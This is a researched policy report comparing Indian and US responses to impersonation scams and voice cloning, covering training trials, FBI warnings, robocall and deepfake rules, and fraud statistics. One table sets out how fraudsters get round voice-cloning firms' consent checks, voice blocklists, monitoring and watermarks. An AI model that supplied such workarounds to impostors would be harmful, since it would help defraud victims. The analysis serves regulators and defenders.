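Institutions can't set rules for calls from relatives, but families can agree to hang up and call back on the usual number. This works equally well however convincing the cloned voice is. The trials described below don't test such rules against cloned voices, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

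### Training and how quickly it fades

The most detailed American trial concerned investment fraud and dates from 2019, before voice cloning was cheap. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,976 adults to watch a three-minute video about common persuasion tricks, read the same material as text, or get no training. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how willing they were to invest in two fraudulent offers and one genuine one, and estimated the chance of losing money in each.

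| | No training | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to invest, fraudulent offers | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Willingness to invest, genuine offer | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 |
| Expected chance of losing money, fraudulent offers | 28.8% | 55.7% | 54.6% |
| Expected chance of losing money, genuine offer | 32.4% | 36.4% | 35.5% |

Untrained participants thought the frauds slightly safer than the genuine investment. Three minutes of training reversed that, but also made participants a little more suspicious of the genuine offer. Six months later the benefit had disappeared, except among people who had received a reminder after three months. The text alone may have harmed people with less financial knowledge, who after six months were less worried about losing money in the frauds than similar people who had received no training.

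A larger and more recent trial in India covered impersonation directly. Roy, Narsi G and Mukherjee (2025), in *ShieldUp!*, divided 3,000 people into three groups. The first spent about 15 minutes on a mobile game that let them experience scams and then explained tricks such as false authority and urgency. The second watched awareness videos and read safety tips from sources including government agencies, much as they would in a public campaign. The third played an unrelated game. Before and after, all three groups took a test that asked them to tell five scams from five genuine situations. The test items were drawn from types that included false couriers and impersonated relatives.

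The scam game improved people's ability to identify scams more than the videos did, and the gain was still present after 21 days. Roy and colleagues describe the effect as "moderate" compared with the unrelated game but give no figure. Their experimental plan shows a follow-up only for the scam game and the videos, so there was probably no untrained group for comparison at 21 days. Both kinds of training also made people suspicious of genuine offers, such as cashback rewards, but this had worn off by the follow-up.

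Extra suspicion can look like skill if a test contains only scams. *Can You Spot a Scam?*, an online experiment in Kenya by Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, found that common tips on spotting scams didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell scams from genuine messages. The tips helped people catch more scams but, as Roy and colleagues note, also made them warier of genuine messages. A bank customer given such tips might hang up on the bank's real fraud department.

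All these tests measured judgement in a survey. In *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, Bird and Mazer (2026) measured money lost, in a randomised trial with 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda. The training was an audio story about a couple receiving scam calls, in which users pressed keys to choose what to do and practised a short routine of stopping, checking and then acting. Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. They also saved more through mobile money, so the training doesn't seem to have frightened them away from it.

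Bird and Mazer also sent the same text message reminders to people with and without training. Trained people who got the reminders filed more fraud complaints with the regulator, up by 0.36 percentage points from 0.7%. The messages did not protect untrained people. This fits the American result, in which a reminder helped preserve the effect of an earlier lesson, and suggests that campaigns consisting only of reminders may do little.

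The Ugandan trial may be useful to India because it worked on any basic phone and at any level of literacy. But the average loss to fraud in Uganda was $22, and the scams were mostly quick requests for a PIN or a payment. Nobody has tested whether 15 minutes of practice would help a person whom a false police officer has kept on camera for three days. In Indian research on payment warnings, *To Pay or Not to Pay?* (2026) found that UPI users considered badges marking a trustworthy payee the most effective prompt, but this doesn't show how much money the badges saved.

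### Operation Level Up

The FBI's Operation Level Up warns people who are already being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The criminal typically befriends the victim online, shows them invented profits on a fake trading platform and encourages them to invest more. The criminal isn't always posing as a particular person or institution, but victims are just as convinced that they are dealing with someone they can trust.

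The FBI and the US Secret Service started Operation Level Up in January 2024. According to Ward (2025), in *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*, agents find victims by starting with digital wallets that receive stolen money. They trace the money back on the cryptocurrency's public ledger to the people who sent it, with help from exchanges and social media companies. They also use complaints to IC3. FOX 26's *Operation Level Up* reports that some people who have reported a scam are still in contact with the criminals.

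Agents email victims and then phone them. They get a week's training in talking to people who don't know they are being defrauded, according to Butler Eagle's *FBI reports progress cracking down on crypto scams on Thursday*. They explain how to check that they work for the government, and they don't ask for money or personal information. One agent told WMAR-2 News that he had called victims at work.

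In 2025 the operation notified 3,780 victims, of whom 78% did not know they were being scammed, according to the FBI. Agents referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved victims $225.9 million in 2025, about 3% of what Americans reported losing to this kind of fraud that year.

The FBI hasn't published a formula for the savings. The clearest explanation is Paniwozik's statement to WMAR-2 News that the figure represents "additional funds that people had planned to send to the scammers". The FBI's examples fit that explanation: a man about to withdraw $750,000 from his retirement account, a woman about to sell her house to invest $500,000, and someone about to borrow $400,000. The estimate therefore seems to depend largely on what victims say they would have done.

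The average saving was about $60,000 per person in 2025. By the end of June 2025, the operation had notified 6,475 people and saved them nearly $401 million, a similar average of about $62,000 each, according to Justice Department figures in Orrick (2025). An FBI supervisor told WKBW's *Crypto balances skyrocketed but cashing out was impossible* that the average loss in these cases was about $140,000, so an average saving of less than half that is plausible.

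The true saving could still be much lower. Some victims would have failed to get the loan or sell the house, or a relative would have stopped them. The 22% who already knew about the scam may have had no plans to send more, and others may have kept paying after the call. The saving could also be higher, because a victim who planned to send $50,000 might have sent another $50,000 a month later.

The FBI could partly check whether its warnings work by using the same public ledger it uses to find victims. If a warned victim's account sends nothing more to the criminals' wallets, the warning probably worked, though the criminals might have given the victim a new wallet address. A comparison group would help more. Agents can't call everyone on the same day, so they could call victims of similar risk in random order and compare how much money those still waiting send with how much those already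 called send.

Older American trials give some support to warning people individually. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2003 trial by the AARP Foundation, in which volunteers phoned 119 people whose names were on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. Some heard a warning about telemarketing fraud, while others answered questions about television. Those who were warned were significantly less likely to fall for a fake sales pitch within five days. In 2014 Scheibe and colleagues tried a similar warning on 895 past fraud victims and called them back two or four weeks later. A warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals than a warning about a different one, but its effect seemed to fade over time, while the other's did not.

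People who believe they have a good investment have no reason to think a radio warning about fraud concerns them. An agent who calls them can refer to their own transfers, answer objections and call again. The call's main advantage is that it comes while they still have money to protect, but it does little to recover money already sent. Of about 60 victims one agent had contacted, only one had got any money back.

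The main weakness of direct warnings is that they can look like scams. Karen, interviewed by WMAR-2 News, thought the FBI's email was a fraud and kept investing. She estimated her total losses at perhaps more than $3 million. Her suspicion was reasonable, because criminals have posed as staff of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and offered to recover stolen money, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Teaching people to distrust unexpected calls from officials also makes it harder for real officials to reach them.

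### Interrupting a digital arrest

Victims of a digital arrest are harder to warn than victims of investment fraud, which can go on for months while the victim is free to answer the phone. A digital arrest may be over in days, and the victim can't speak freely to anyone but the scammers. A call from the real police would sound like part of the scheme, so a warning in person is probably the most convincing.

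Indian police and bank staff have interrupted scams in progress in a few cases. In November 2024, police in Bhopal, in central India, went to the home of a businessman whom fake officers had kept on a video call for about six hours. The callers hung up when the real officers asked them for identification, and he lost no money. The same month, staff at a State Bank of India branch in Hyderabad noticed that an older customer who wanted to withdraw his fixed deposits early seemed distressed. They delayed the transaction, asked him to come back with a relative and eventually put him in touch with the 1930 helpline, saving him about ₹13 lakh (roughly $15,000).

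Neither rescue depended on the victim recognizing the scam. In Bhopal someone alerted the police, and in Hyderabad the customer had to visit a branch to withdraw his savings. If he had been able to withdraw them on his phone, no employee would have seen his face. MicroSave describes another Hyderabad case, in which fake investigators controlled a 67-year-old woman for 17 days and took ₹5.5 crore (about $600,000) before her family understood what was happening.

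Newspapers are much more likely to report a rescue than a failed attempt, so these cases don't show how often intervention works. Banks could record each time staff question a customer about a suspected digital arrest, what the customer decides, and whether a fraud complaint follows. These records would also show how often staff delay a customer who is upset but not being defrauded.

India could also adopt the FBI's method of finding victims through the criminals' accounts. When one victim reports a mule account to 1930, the bank can see who else has recently paid into it. Some of those people may still be on a video call with the scammers. Police or branch staff could visit them, or phone a relative if the customer has named a trusted person under RBI's draft rules. Some would have paid the account for an ordinary reason, and a police visit could alarm them. But the warnings would go to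 a few people the bank already has reason to worry about, and wouldn't depend on a frightened victim remembering a radio broadcast.

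## Rules on cloned voices and the companies that supply them

The measures described so far work the same way whether the caller's voice is real or synthetic. Both countries have also made rules about synthetic voices, and the companies that sell voice-cloning software have their own checks. Most of these rules bind people and companies that the authorities can find, such as telemarketers, platforms and software firms. A gang in a scam compound can ignore the rules, so they affect it mainly through the people and companies it depends on.

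### Artificial voices under US robocall law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) bans most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called agreed beforehand. Congress didn't define either term. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling that took effect on 8 February 2024, confirmed that cloned voices and other AI-generated speech count as artificial. Callers who use them need consent, must say at the start who is responsible for the call and, when selling something, must offer a way to opt out. No commenter opposed this reading, and 26 state attorneys general had asked for it.

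The commissioners rejected the likely defence that software which talks and answers like a person is equivalent to a live agent. They cited their earlier decision on soundboards, which let a live operator play recorded phrases during a call. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per violation, and a court can triple that amount if the caller acted knowingly. State attorneys general can sue too.

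The ruling adds little against impersonation fraud, because a criminal who clones a grandson's voice to steal bail money is already committing a much more serious offence than calling without consent. It may also not cover software that changes a live speaker's voice into someone else's, which would be useful for scam calls. The commissioners reasoned that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", but a person is speaking when this software is used. Other passages in the ruling use broader wording, so a court could decide either way.

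Federal trial judges no longer have to follow the FCC's view that AI-generated speech is an artificial voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). In June 2025 the US Supreme Court decided, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that they may interpret the TCPA for themselves. Many would probably agree with the FCC, since a federal appeals court described AI-generated speech as an artificial voice in 2023.

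### The fake Biden calls

The ruling came 18 days after the New Hampshire robocalls that imitated President Biden. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against him, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two versions in Biden's voice, made with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

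Kramer then looked up a former chair of the state Democratic Party in campaign finance records and had the calls display that person's number. On Sunday evening, two days before the primary, a broadcasting firm placed 9,581 calls urging Democrats to save their vote for November. The calls led to four sets of proceedings.

| Date | Brought by | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | FCC, against the carrier Lingo Telecom | Call-signing rules | $1 million settlement and stricter checks on customers |
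| September 2024 | FCC, against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans harmful spoofing | $6 million fine |
| June 2025 | New Hampshire prosecutors | State laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquitted on all 22 counts |
| November 2025 | League of Women Voters and three voters | Voting Rights Act, TCPA and state election law | $7,500 for each voter, and a nationwide ban on repeating the conduct |

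None of these cases was decided under the AI ruling. The calls came before it, and Dori (2024), a telecoms lawyer, noted that the FCC had not accused either Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA. The FCC fined Kramer for the false number, and said of the cloned voice only that it could be further evidence of a spoofer's intent.

The voters did sue under the TCPA. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) relied on the statute itself, and because Kramer's message was a recording, the voters could have made the same claim if a human impressionist had voiced it. Each was due $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under state law, amounts the court tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three had realised that the caller wasn't Biden and had voted, but they didn't have to show that the call deceived them. This makes the claim more practical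 than fraud for people who hang up in time.

At his criminal trial, Kramer admitted arranging the calls but told the jury that he had meant them as a warning about AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party hadn't approved the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. The jury, which needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, acquitted him. It isn't clear from the verdict whether either argument persuaded the jurors.

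Investigators had unusually good evidence. The carriers identified one another, the broadcasting firm named its client, and Kramer handed over his emails. Even so, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in December 2025 he was refusing to pay the fine or the damages. The FCC can't collect an unpaid fine itself and relies on the Justice Department to sue. Lingo settled because it needed to stay on good terms with its regulator. A foreign gang would be harder to identify than Kramer and no more willing to pay.

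### Telling people that a voice is synthetic

In August 2024 the FCC proposed further rules that would require callers using an AI-generated voice to say so at the start of each call. When asking for consent, they would also have to explain that it might cover AI-generated calls (Federal Register, 2024). The FCC also asked whether a special tone or icon might work better than a spoken announcement. People with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to make their own calls would be exempt from the consent and identification rules.

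The proposal covered only outgoing calls, so a bank could still answer its phones with a chatbot without telling callers. The FCC had not adopted it when Donald Trump won the presidency, and the agency has since shown signs of loosening its rules instead, Insurance Journal reported.

Disclosing that a voice is artificial would help people who object to automated sales calls, but an impostor would not disclose it. If most honest callers did, some people might assume that a caller who disclosed nothing was human, which would help the impostor.

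In August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, petitioned the FCC to move in the opposite direction. It asked the agency to let political organisations make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with artificial or recorded voices, according to Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and improve polling. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, warned of "a huge opportunity for abuse" close to an election. When comments closed on 19 October, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). Granting the petition wouldn't legalise fraud, but it could make unsolicited calls with recordings of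 familiar voices more common.

### The FTC's rule and the companies that sell the tools

The FTC's Impersonation Rule, in force since April 2024, applies to anyone who falsely poses as a government agency or a business, with or without AI, so it is probably more useful against fraud than a rule about voices. The FTC names six of its twelve cases under the rule, including cases against a collector of invented debts and a debt-relief scheme aimed at older people, and describes none of them as using AI. Some of the other six may have involved AI, although the FTC would have had good reason to publicise a cloned voice. None of the $70 million in redress can therefore be credited to action against AI-enabled fraud.

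The FTC's impersonation rule doesn't cover someone who poses as a private individual, so a caller using a grandchild's cloned voice breaks other laws but not this one. When the FTC adopted the rule in February 2024, it proposed extending it to impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether to make companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, customers were using for impersonation. Under that change, a voice-cloning firm that ignored repeated complaints about a customer could have had to pay refunds and penalties. In mid-2026 the FTC still described the rule as covering impersonators of agencies and businesses, so it seems not to have adopted the extension.

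The FTC can already pursue some suppliers. In 2025 it reached a settlement with Paddle, a British payment processor that allegedly collected money for fake technical support operations in Cyprus. Because Paddle operated in the United States through a subsidiary, the FTC presents the case as part of its work against US-based companies that help foreign fraudsters. Under the FTC's telemarketing rules, a company that gives substantial help to a dishonest telemarketer is liable if it knows about the deception or deliberately avoids finding out.

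"Reason to know" would be easier for the FTC to prove, and would give suppliers more reason to check what their customers are doing. The objection is that almost any general-purpose voice tool can be used for impersonation, so a cautious supplier might refuse satirists and small film-makers. A volunteer who publishes free software also has no customers to monitor.

### Bills in Congress and the states

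The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in the US Congress in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. The AI Scam Prevention Act, introduced that December, would ban using AI to impersonate a person with intent to defraud. The NO FAKES Act would give people a right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness, and would make companies liable for products designed mainly to produce unauthorised copies. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

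Some states have moved faster. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, lets people sue the supplier of a tool whose main purpose is to copy voices or likenesses without permission. A general voice-cloning service could reasonably argue that its main purpose is something else, such as making audiobooks. Pennsylvania made it a crime in 2025 to pass off a fake voice or image as genuine with intent to injure, exploit or defraud. California's AI Transparency Act, due to take effect in August 2026, will require AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden markers in synthetic images, video and audio and offer the public a free detection tool.

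The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. In late November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing any move to override state laws on AI risks, Insurance Journal reported. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court.

Harsher penalties have the same weakness as the case against Kramer, because they apply only after the offender is caught. They could deter someone in Ohio who clones a neighbour's voice, but they are less likely to deter someone working in a guarded compound in Cambodia, perhaps against their will, who faces more immediate dangers than a longer American sentence.

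### India's rules on synthetic content

India has addressed the tools and the platforms in one set of rules. In February 2026 the IT ministry amended the rules for internet intermediaries, which are companies that carry or host other people's content. The amendments cover audio, images and video that software has created or altered to look or sound real, but exempt ordinary editing, such as removing background noise.

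A company whose service creates synthetic content must use technical measures to stop people from making certain kinds, including forged documents and deceptive depictions of a real person's identity or voice. It must clearly label other synthetic content, with a spoken notice at the start of audio, and embed a lasting identifier where technically feasible. The largest social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36.

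On paper, the Indian duty to prevent deceptive voices goes further than any federal rule in force in the United States, because it applies before anyone has been defrauded. Its effect depends largely on whether a voice-cloning firm counts as an intermediary. The usual penalty for breaking the rules is losing legal immunity for content posted by users. That is a serious threat to a social network, but much less of one to a company that sells software and hosts nothing, or to a foreign supplier with no staff or assets in India.

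Labelling and removal suit content that people post publicly, such as a fake video of a minister recommending an investment. Removal within three hours is quick for an advertisement that might otherwise run for days. Digital arrest calls are not posted publicly, so platforms cannot label them, and WhatsApp's encryption prevents the company from listening in.

### The draft law on digital arrest

India's Supreme Court has asked for a criminal law against the fraud itself. On 28 July 2026, the Chief Justice suggested making digital arrest a separate offence, with harsher punishment and the power to freeze the accused's assets, according to The Pioneer's *SC asks Union Gov to consider defining digital arrest in criminal law* (2026). Justice Bagchi also raised deepfakes and noted that the Court could not create an offence itself.

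India's Attorney General said that existing law already covered digital arrest, while the Solicitor General said that a forthcoming bill would "possibly" deal with digital arrests, deepfakes and other online crimes. The government hoped to introduce the bill in the session of Parliament then under way, according to Hindustan Times' *Define digital arrest as a standalone offence* (2026). On 28 October, the Chief Justice said that judges should punish the scammers before trial if the law gave "any scope" to do so, as Roy (2026) reported in *Digital arrest scamsters must be dealt with ruthlessly*.

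The Attorney General has a point, since Indian criminal law already covers cheating by impersonation, posing as a public servant, extortion and organised cybercrime, and a digital arrest can involve all four. A separate offence could still help local police officers who aren't sure which section to use, and it would let the crime bureau count the cases. Longer sentences alone would do little, because the organisers are abroad and hard to reach. Punishment before trial is especially risky in these cases because the people police can reach most easily are mule account holders, some of whom the gangs have also deceived.

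In August, a member of the ruling party proposed a separate bill to penalize the misuse of deepfakes, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026). It is a private member's bill, and India's Parliament has not passed one since 1970, so it matters mainly as a signal to the government.

### What voice-cloning companies check

A typical voice-cloning service asks a customer to upload a short recording of a voice, and can then read out any text in that voice. The supplier can intervene at several points.

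| Check | How it works | How a fraudster can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The speaker reads out a set phrase, and software compares it with the uploaded recording | Use a service that only asks customers to tick a box |
| Blocked voices | Software compares the recording with a list of politicians or other public figures | Clone a private person, whose voice isn't on any list |
| Monitoring | The supplier scans scripts and account activity for signs of fraud, and closes accounts | Open a new account, or reword the script |
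| Watermark | The software hides a signal in the audio that a detector can find later | Send it down a phone line, where no one is checking for it |

In a review published in March 2025, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested the safeguards on six voice-cloning products by trying to clone a voice from publicly available audio. Its researchers succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked users only to confirm, for instance by ticking a box, that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript made cloning harder by requiring a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI did so by requiring audio recorded live for a customer's first clone. Four of the six companies, including Descript, let people open an account with no more than a name or an email address.

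The review covered only six products, and companies can change their checks in a week, so its findings are weak evidence about the same products in December 2026. It does show that stronger checks were commercially possible, since two competitors already used them. Some larger companies had been stricter still. Microsoft limits its cloning service to approved customers and requires a recorded statement from the person whose voice they want to use. In 2024, OpenAI previewed a tool that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio, but restricted it to a small group of partners.

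Consent checks protect the owner of a voice, but they don't stop a caller posing as a CBI officer, who can use one of the stock voices that every service supplies. Monitoring is the only one of these checks that could catch that. A supplier can read every script its software speaks, which a phone company can't do with a call. A script that mentions an arrest warrant, a "safe account" and a demand to stay on the line should be easy to spot. But banks record such lines to train their staff, and crime dramas use them too, so a person would have to review the flagged accounts. Monitoring is harder in a live conversation, where the software receives one sentence at a time.

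### Phone lines, open models and foreign suppliers

A watermark has to survive transmission to the victim. An ordinary phone line carries only frequencies up to about 3,400 hertz, and mobile networks compress speech further by discarding sounds a listener won't miss. That compression may well remove a watermark designed to be inaudible. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarking methods against 22 kinds of distortion and deliberate attack, and none withstood them all.

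Even a watermark that survived would need a detector, and different companies' watermarks need different detectors. Banks and phone companies would have to install them and decide how to handle false alarms. Identifying cloned voices after the call is more realistic. Pindrop, which sells protection against voice fraud, analysed the fake Biden recording and correctly identified ElevenLabs' software as its source. Such analysis helps investigators, but only after the victim has taken the call.

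Suppliers cannot enforce their checks on people who run the software on their own computers. Several capable voice-cloning models are free to download. One of them, Chatterbox, which Resemble AI released in 2025, watermarks everything it produces, but anyone who can edit the code can remove that step. Microsoft released an open speech model, VibeVoice, in August 2025 and withdrew the code within weeks after finding that people had misused it, but it could not recall the copies others had already made.

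American and Indian regulators can put pressure on a foreign supplier that wants customers, card payments or app store listings in their country. A small service that takes cryptocurrency and advertises to criminals on Telegram needs none of these, so it is harder to pressure.

### The scam accounts AI companies report closing

Chatbot companies publish reports on the criminals they find among their users. In June 2025 OpenAI described a group, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages offering easy online work, for which victims then had to pay. In February 2026 it reported on accounts that posed as law firms to people who had already lost money to scams. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users was using its model Claude and others to help romance scammers write emotionally convincing messages. Meta said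 it had closed 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025 and had worked with OpenAI to disrupt one of the centres.

These reports are better evidence of how criminals use AI than of how often they do. They mostly describe criminals using it for text, such as translations, first messages and replies in a fluent, friendly tone. This may partly reflect who is reporting, since a chatbot company would not see voices cloned with another company's tool. A gang that contacts thousands of strangers also has more use for cheap translation than for a clone of one person's voice.

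OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to run them. The comparison counts only the scams OpenAI recognised, and a criminal who asks for a polite message about an overdue payment looks like any other customer. The companies also don't say how many banned users returned under another name, though they could estimate this from payment details and device records. WhatsApp's figure of 6.8 million has the same limitation, since a scam centre can register accounts in bulk.

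### What could reach a criminal

Rules that require consent for robocalls, disclosure at the start of a call or labels on synthetic content depend on the caller or uploader obeying them. They have other benefits, such as sparing people unwanted calls, but a fraudster can ignore them at no extra risk. Criminal law applies to fraudsters, but in practice it reaches local helpers and careless amateurs more often than organisers.

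Duties on suppliers have a better chance of working, because they can stop a fraudster who has no intention of obeying the law. They are most likely to stop someone like the magician Kramer hired to clone Biden's voice, who wanted a convincing clone quickly and used the most convenient product. A consent check at ElevenLabs, or a block on Biden's voice of the kind the company has since added for some politicians, would at least have slowed him down. An organised gang could avoid these checks with one technically competent member and a downloaded model, and could then supply cloned voices to every caller in its compound.

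Regulators could get more from voice-cloning companies by asking them to keep records as well as prevent misuse. A company that keeps the uploaded recording, the script and the payment details for a year could tell police who made a particular clone, and perhaps which other voices the same customer had copied, in time to warn the families of those people. But storing thousands of people's voices creates a privacy risk, because a thief who stole the recordings could use them to make more clones.

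## Why reported digital arrests fell in India while US impersonation losses rose

Indians filed 123,672 complaints about digital arrest in 2024 but only 21,928 in the first eight months of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total will be about 33,000, 73% lower than in 2024. Americans reported losing almost twice as much to government impostors in 2025 as in 2024, according to the FBI. The two countries count different things, and several Indian measures began within weeks of one another, so these totals are weaker evidence than they seem that India's measures worked and America's didn't.

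### The Indian figures

India's national crime statistics have no category for digital arrest, according to Frank on Fraud's *Digital Arrest Scams Explained* (2026), so the national figures come from complaints to the cybercrime portal. A minister gave the totals up to 2024 in a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), Parliament's upper house. SCC Online's *From RBI SOPs to a Call "Kill Switch"* (2026) takes the 2025 complaints from the government's August 2026 status report to the Supreme Court. The losses for January to August 2026 come from Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026).

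Kuvera's *What is Digital Arrest Scam. How to Identify and Report it*, a blog post from an investment platform, gives running totals of digital arrest losses and complaints in India from 2022 to May 2026. Subtracting the other years leaves about ₹1,211 crore lost and 58,239 complaints in 2025. The complaint count exactly matches the status report, so Kuvera was probably using official data.

| Period | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
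|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | ₹91 crore | ₹23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | ₹339 crore | ₹56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | ₹1,936 crore | ₹1.57 lakh |
| 2025 | 58,239 | About ₹1,211 crore | ₹2.08 lakh |
| January to August 2026 | 21,928 | ₹647 crore | ₹2.95 lakh |

Complaints have fallen faster than losses since 2024, so the average loss per complaint has nearly doubled. At the 2026 rate, victims would lose about ₹970 crore (roughly $110 million) over the year, half the 2024 total but almost three times the 2023 total.

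Journalists have obtained other Home Ministry figures for 2025, but the complaint counts differ by a factor of ten. ThePrint's *MHA data shows digital arrest scams are on a decline in India* (2026) reported 17,264 cases. ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025* (2026) reported that digital arrests made up 6% of all cyber fraud cases and 9% of losses. The news agency IANS (2026) put their share of losses at 8%, based on an early total.

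| Source for 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Status report and Kuvera | 58,239 | About ₹1,211 crore |
| ThePrint, direct count | 17,264 | ₹644 crore |
| ThePrint, worked out from shares | About 169,000 | About ₹2,025 crore |
| IANS, worked out from a share | Not given | About ₹1,585 crore |

The lowest count can't cover the whole year, because the Rajya Sabha reply lists 17,718 complaints for January and February 2025 alone. The highest would mean losses didn't fall at all that year. The status report's series is the most trustworthy, since it continues the figures given to Parliament. According to Mohanty, the government's sixth report to the Court, in November 2026, again recorded a decline in both complaints and losses. But the size of the fall depends on which complaints officials count as digital arrests.

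Police in the southern state of Karnataka recorded 1,129 digital arrest cases in 2024 and 345 in 2025, yet victims lost almost the same amount, ₹219 crore and then ₹215 crore, according to Deccan Herald's *Digital arrest cases drop in Karnataka but cyber crooks evolving* (2026). The average loss rose from ₹19.4 lakh to ₹62.4 lakh. If the police and the portal count money in the same way, these 345 cases made up 0.6% of India's complaints in 2025 and about 18% of its losses. A few very large thefts seem to account for much of the money, so complaints could fall sharply while the gangs' income fell much less.

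### The American figures

The FBI and the FTC both recorded a rise in government impersonation in 2025, but the FBI's increase was far steeper. The FTC figures below come from MyChesCo's *FTC Reports Imposter Scam Losses Hit $3.5 Billion in 2025* (2026).

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, government impersonation complaints | 17,367 | 32,424 | +87% |
| FBI, government impersonation losses | $406m | $798m | +97% |
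| FTC, government impersonation losses | $789m | About $920m | +17% |
| FTC, business impersonation losses | $866m | Nearly $1bn | About +15% |

Losses reported to the FBI rose mainly because many more people complained. The average loss barely changed, from about $23,400 to $24,600, so a few enormous thefts can't explain the increase. One likely reason for the extra complaints is that a larger share of victims went to the FBI. Losses reported to the bureau were roughly half of those reported to the FTC in 2024 and almost 90% in 2025. FBI staff may also have put more complaints in this category than before.

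The FTC's 17% is probably closer to the growth in actual losses, because the FTC already had the larger total and a change in where victims report would affect it less. The FTC's reports of government impostors rose 40%, more than twice as fast as the losses, which makes sense if many of the new reports concerned toll texts that took little or no money. Losses to all consumer fraud rose about 25% in the FTC's data, so losses to government impostors grew more slowly than fraud losses overall. In the FBI's data, they grew much faster than total losses, which rose 26%.

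Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) links the rise to AI tools for voice and messaging. Even if all 260 complaints that mention AI were new, they would account for less than 2% of the increase. The argument that AI played a larger role therefore depends on what the tools can do, not on the complaints. The article also notes that the rise coincided with upheaval in the federal workforce, but the FBI gave no evidence of a connection.

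The Indian and American figures also differ in scope. Digital arrest is one script, while government impersonation covers everything from a toll text to a false federal agent. A rise in other scripts could therefore have hidden a fall in fake arrests in the United States. Frank on Fraud says that criminals are using similar tactics on immigrant communities in the United States, but that American agencies don't use the term "digital arrest". The nearest official sign is a November 2025 FBI alert about criminals who pose as Chinese police to defraud Chinese speakers in the United States. India publishes no total for all government impersonation, so a gang that switched from posing as CBI officers to offering false tax refunds would drop out of the digital arrest count even if it stole just as much.

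### When the Indian fall began

Annual totals don't show changes within a year. NE Herald's *Indians reported losing Rs 11,333 cr to cyber fraud* gives I4C's figures of 63,481 digital arrest complaints and ₹1,616 crore in losses for the first nine months of 2024. Combining these with the Rajya Sabha's figures for early 2025 gives monthly rates for periods shorter than a year.

| Period | Complaints a month | Losses a month | Average loss |
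|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2024 | 7,053 | ₹180 crore | ₹2.55 lakh |
| October to December 2024 | 20,064 | ₹107 crore | ₹53,000 |
| January and February 2025 | 8,859 | ₹105 crore | ₹1.19 lakh |
| March to December 2025 | 4,052 | ₹100 crore | ₹2.47 lakh |
| January to August 2026 | 2,741 | ₹81 crore | ₹2.95 lakh |

Losses apparently fell by about 40% in the last quarter of 2024 and then stayed near ₹100 crore a month for more than a year. Complaints nearly tripled at first, then fell.

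The nine-month figures may have been incomplete. They put losses to all cyber fraud at ₹11,333 crore, while the full-year total was ₹22,845 crore, so either fraud of every kind rose sharply in the last quarter or I4C later revised the earlier months upwards. A revision would make the surge in complaints smaller, but it would also reduce the last quarter's losses, because more of the year's total would fall in January to September. The drop in losses therefore looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

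The surge also added many complaints with small losses, which lowered the 2024 average and made the later rise in average loss look larger. Compared with the first nine months of 2024, the average loss in 2026 is only about 16% higher. On the same baseline, complaints are down 61%, rather than the headline 73%, and losses are down 55%.

### Awareness and call blocking

Two of the possible explanations fit the timing. India's filter for spoofed foreign calls went live on 17 October 2024, and Prime Minister Modi's broadcast about digital arrest followed ten days later. The campaign continued with a public event in Delhi on 27 November, according to another reply in the Rajya Sabha.

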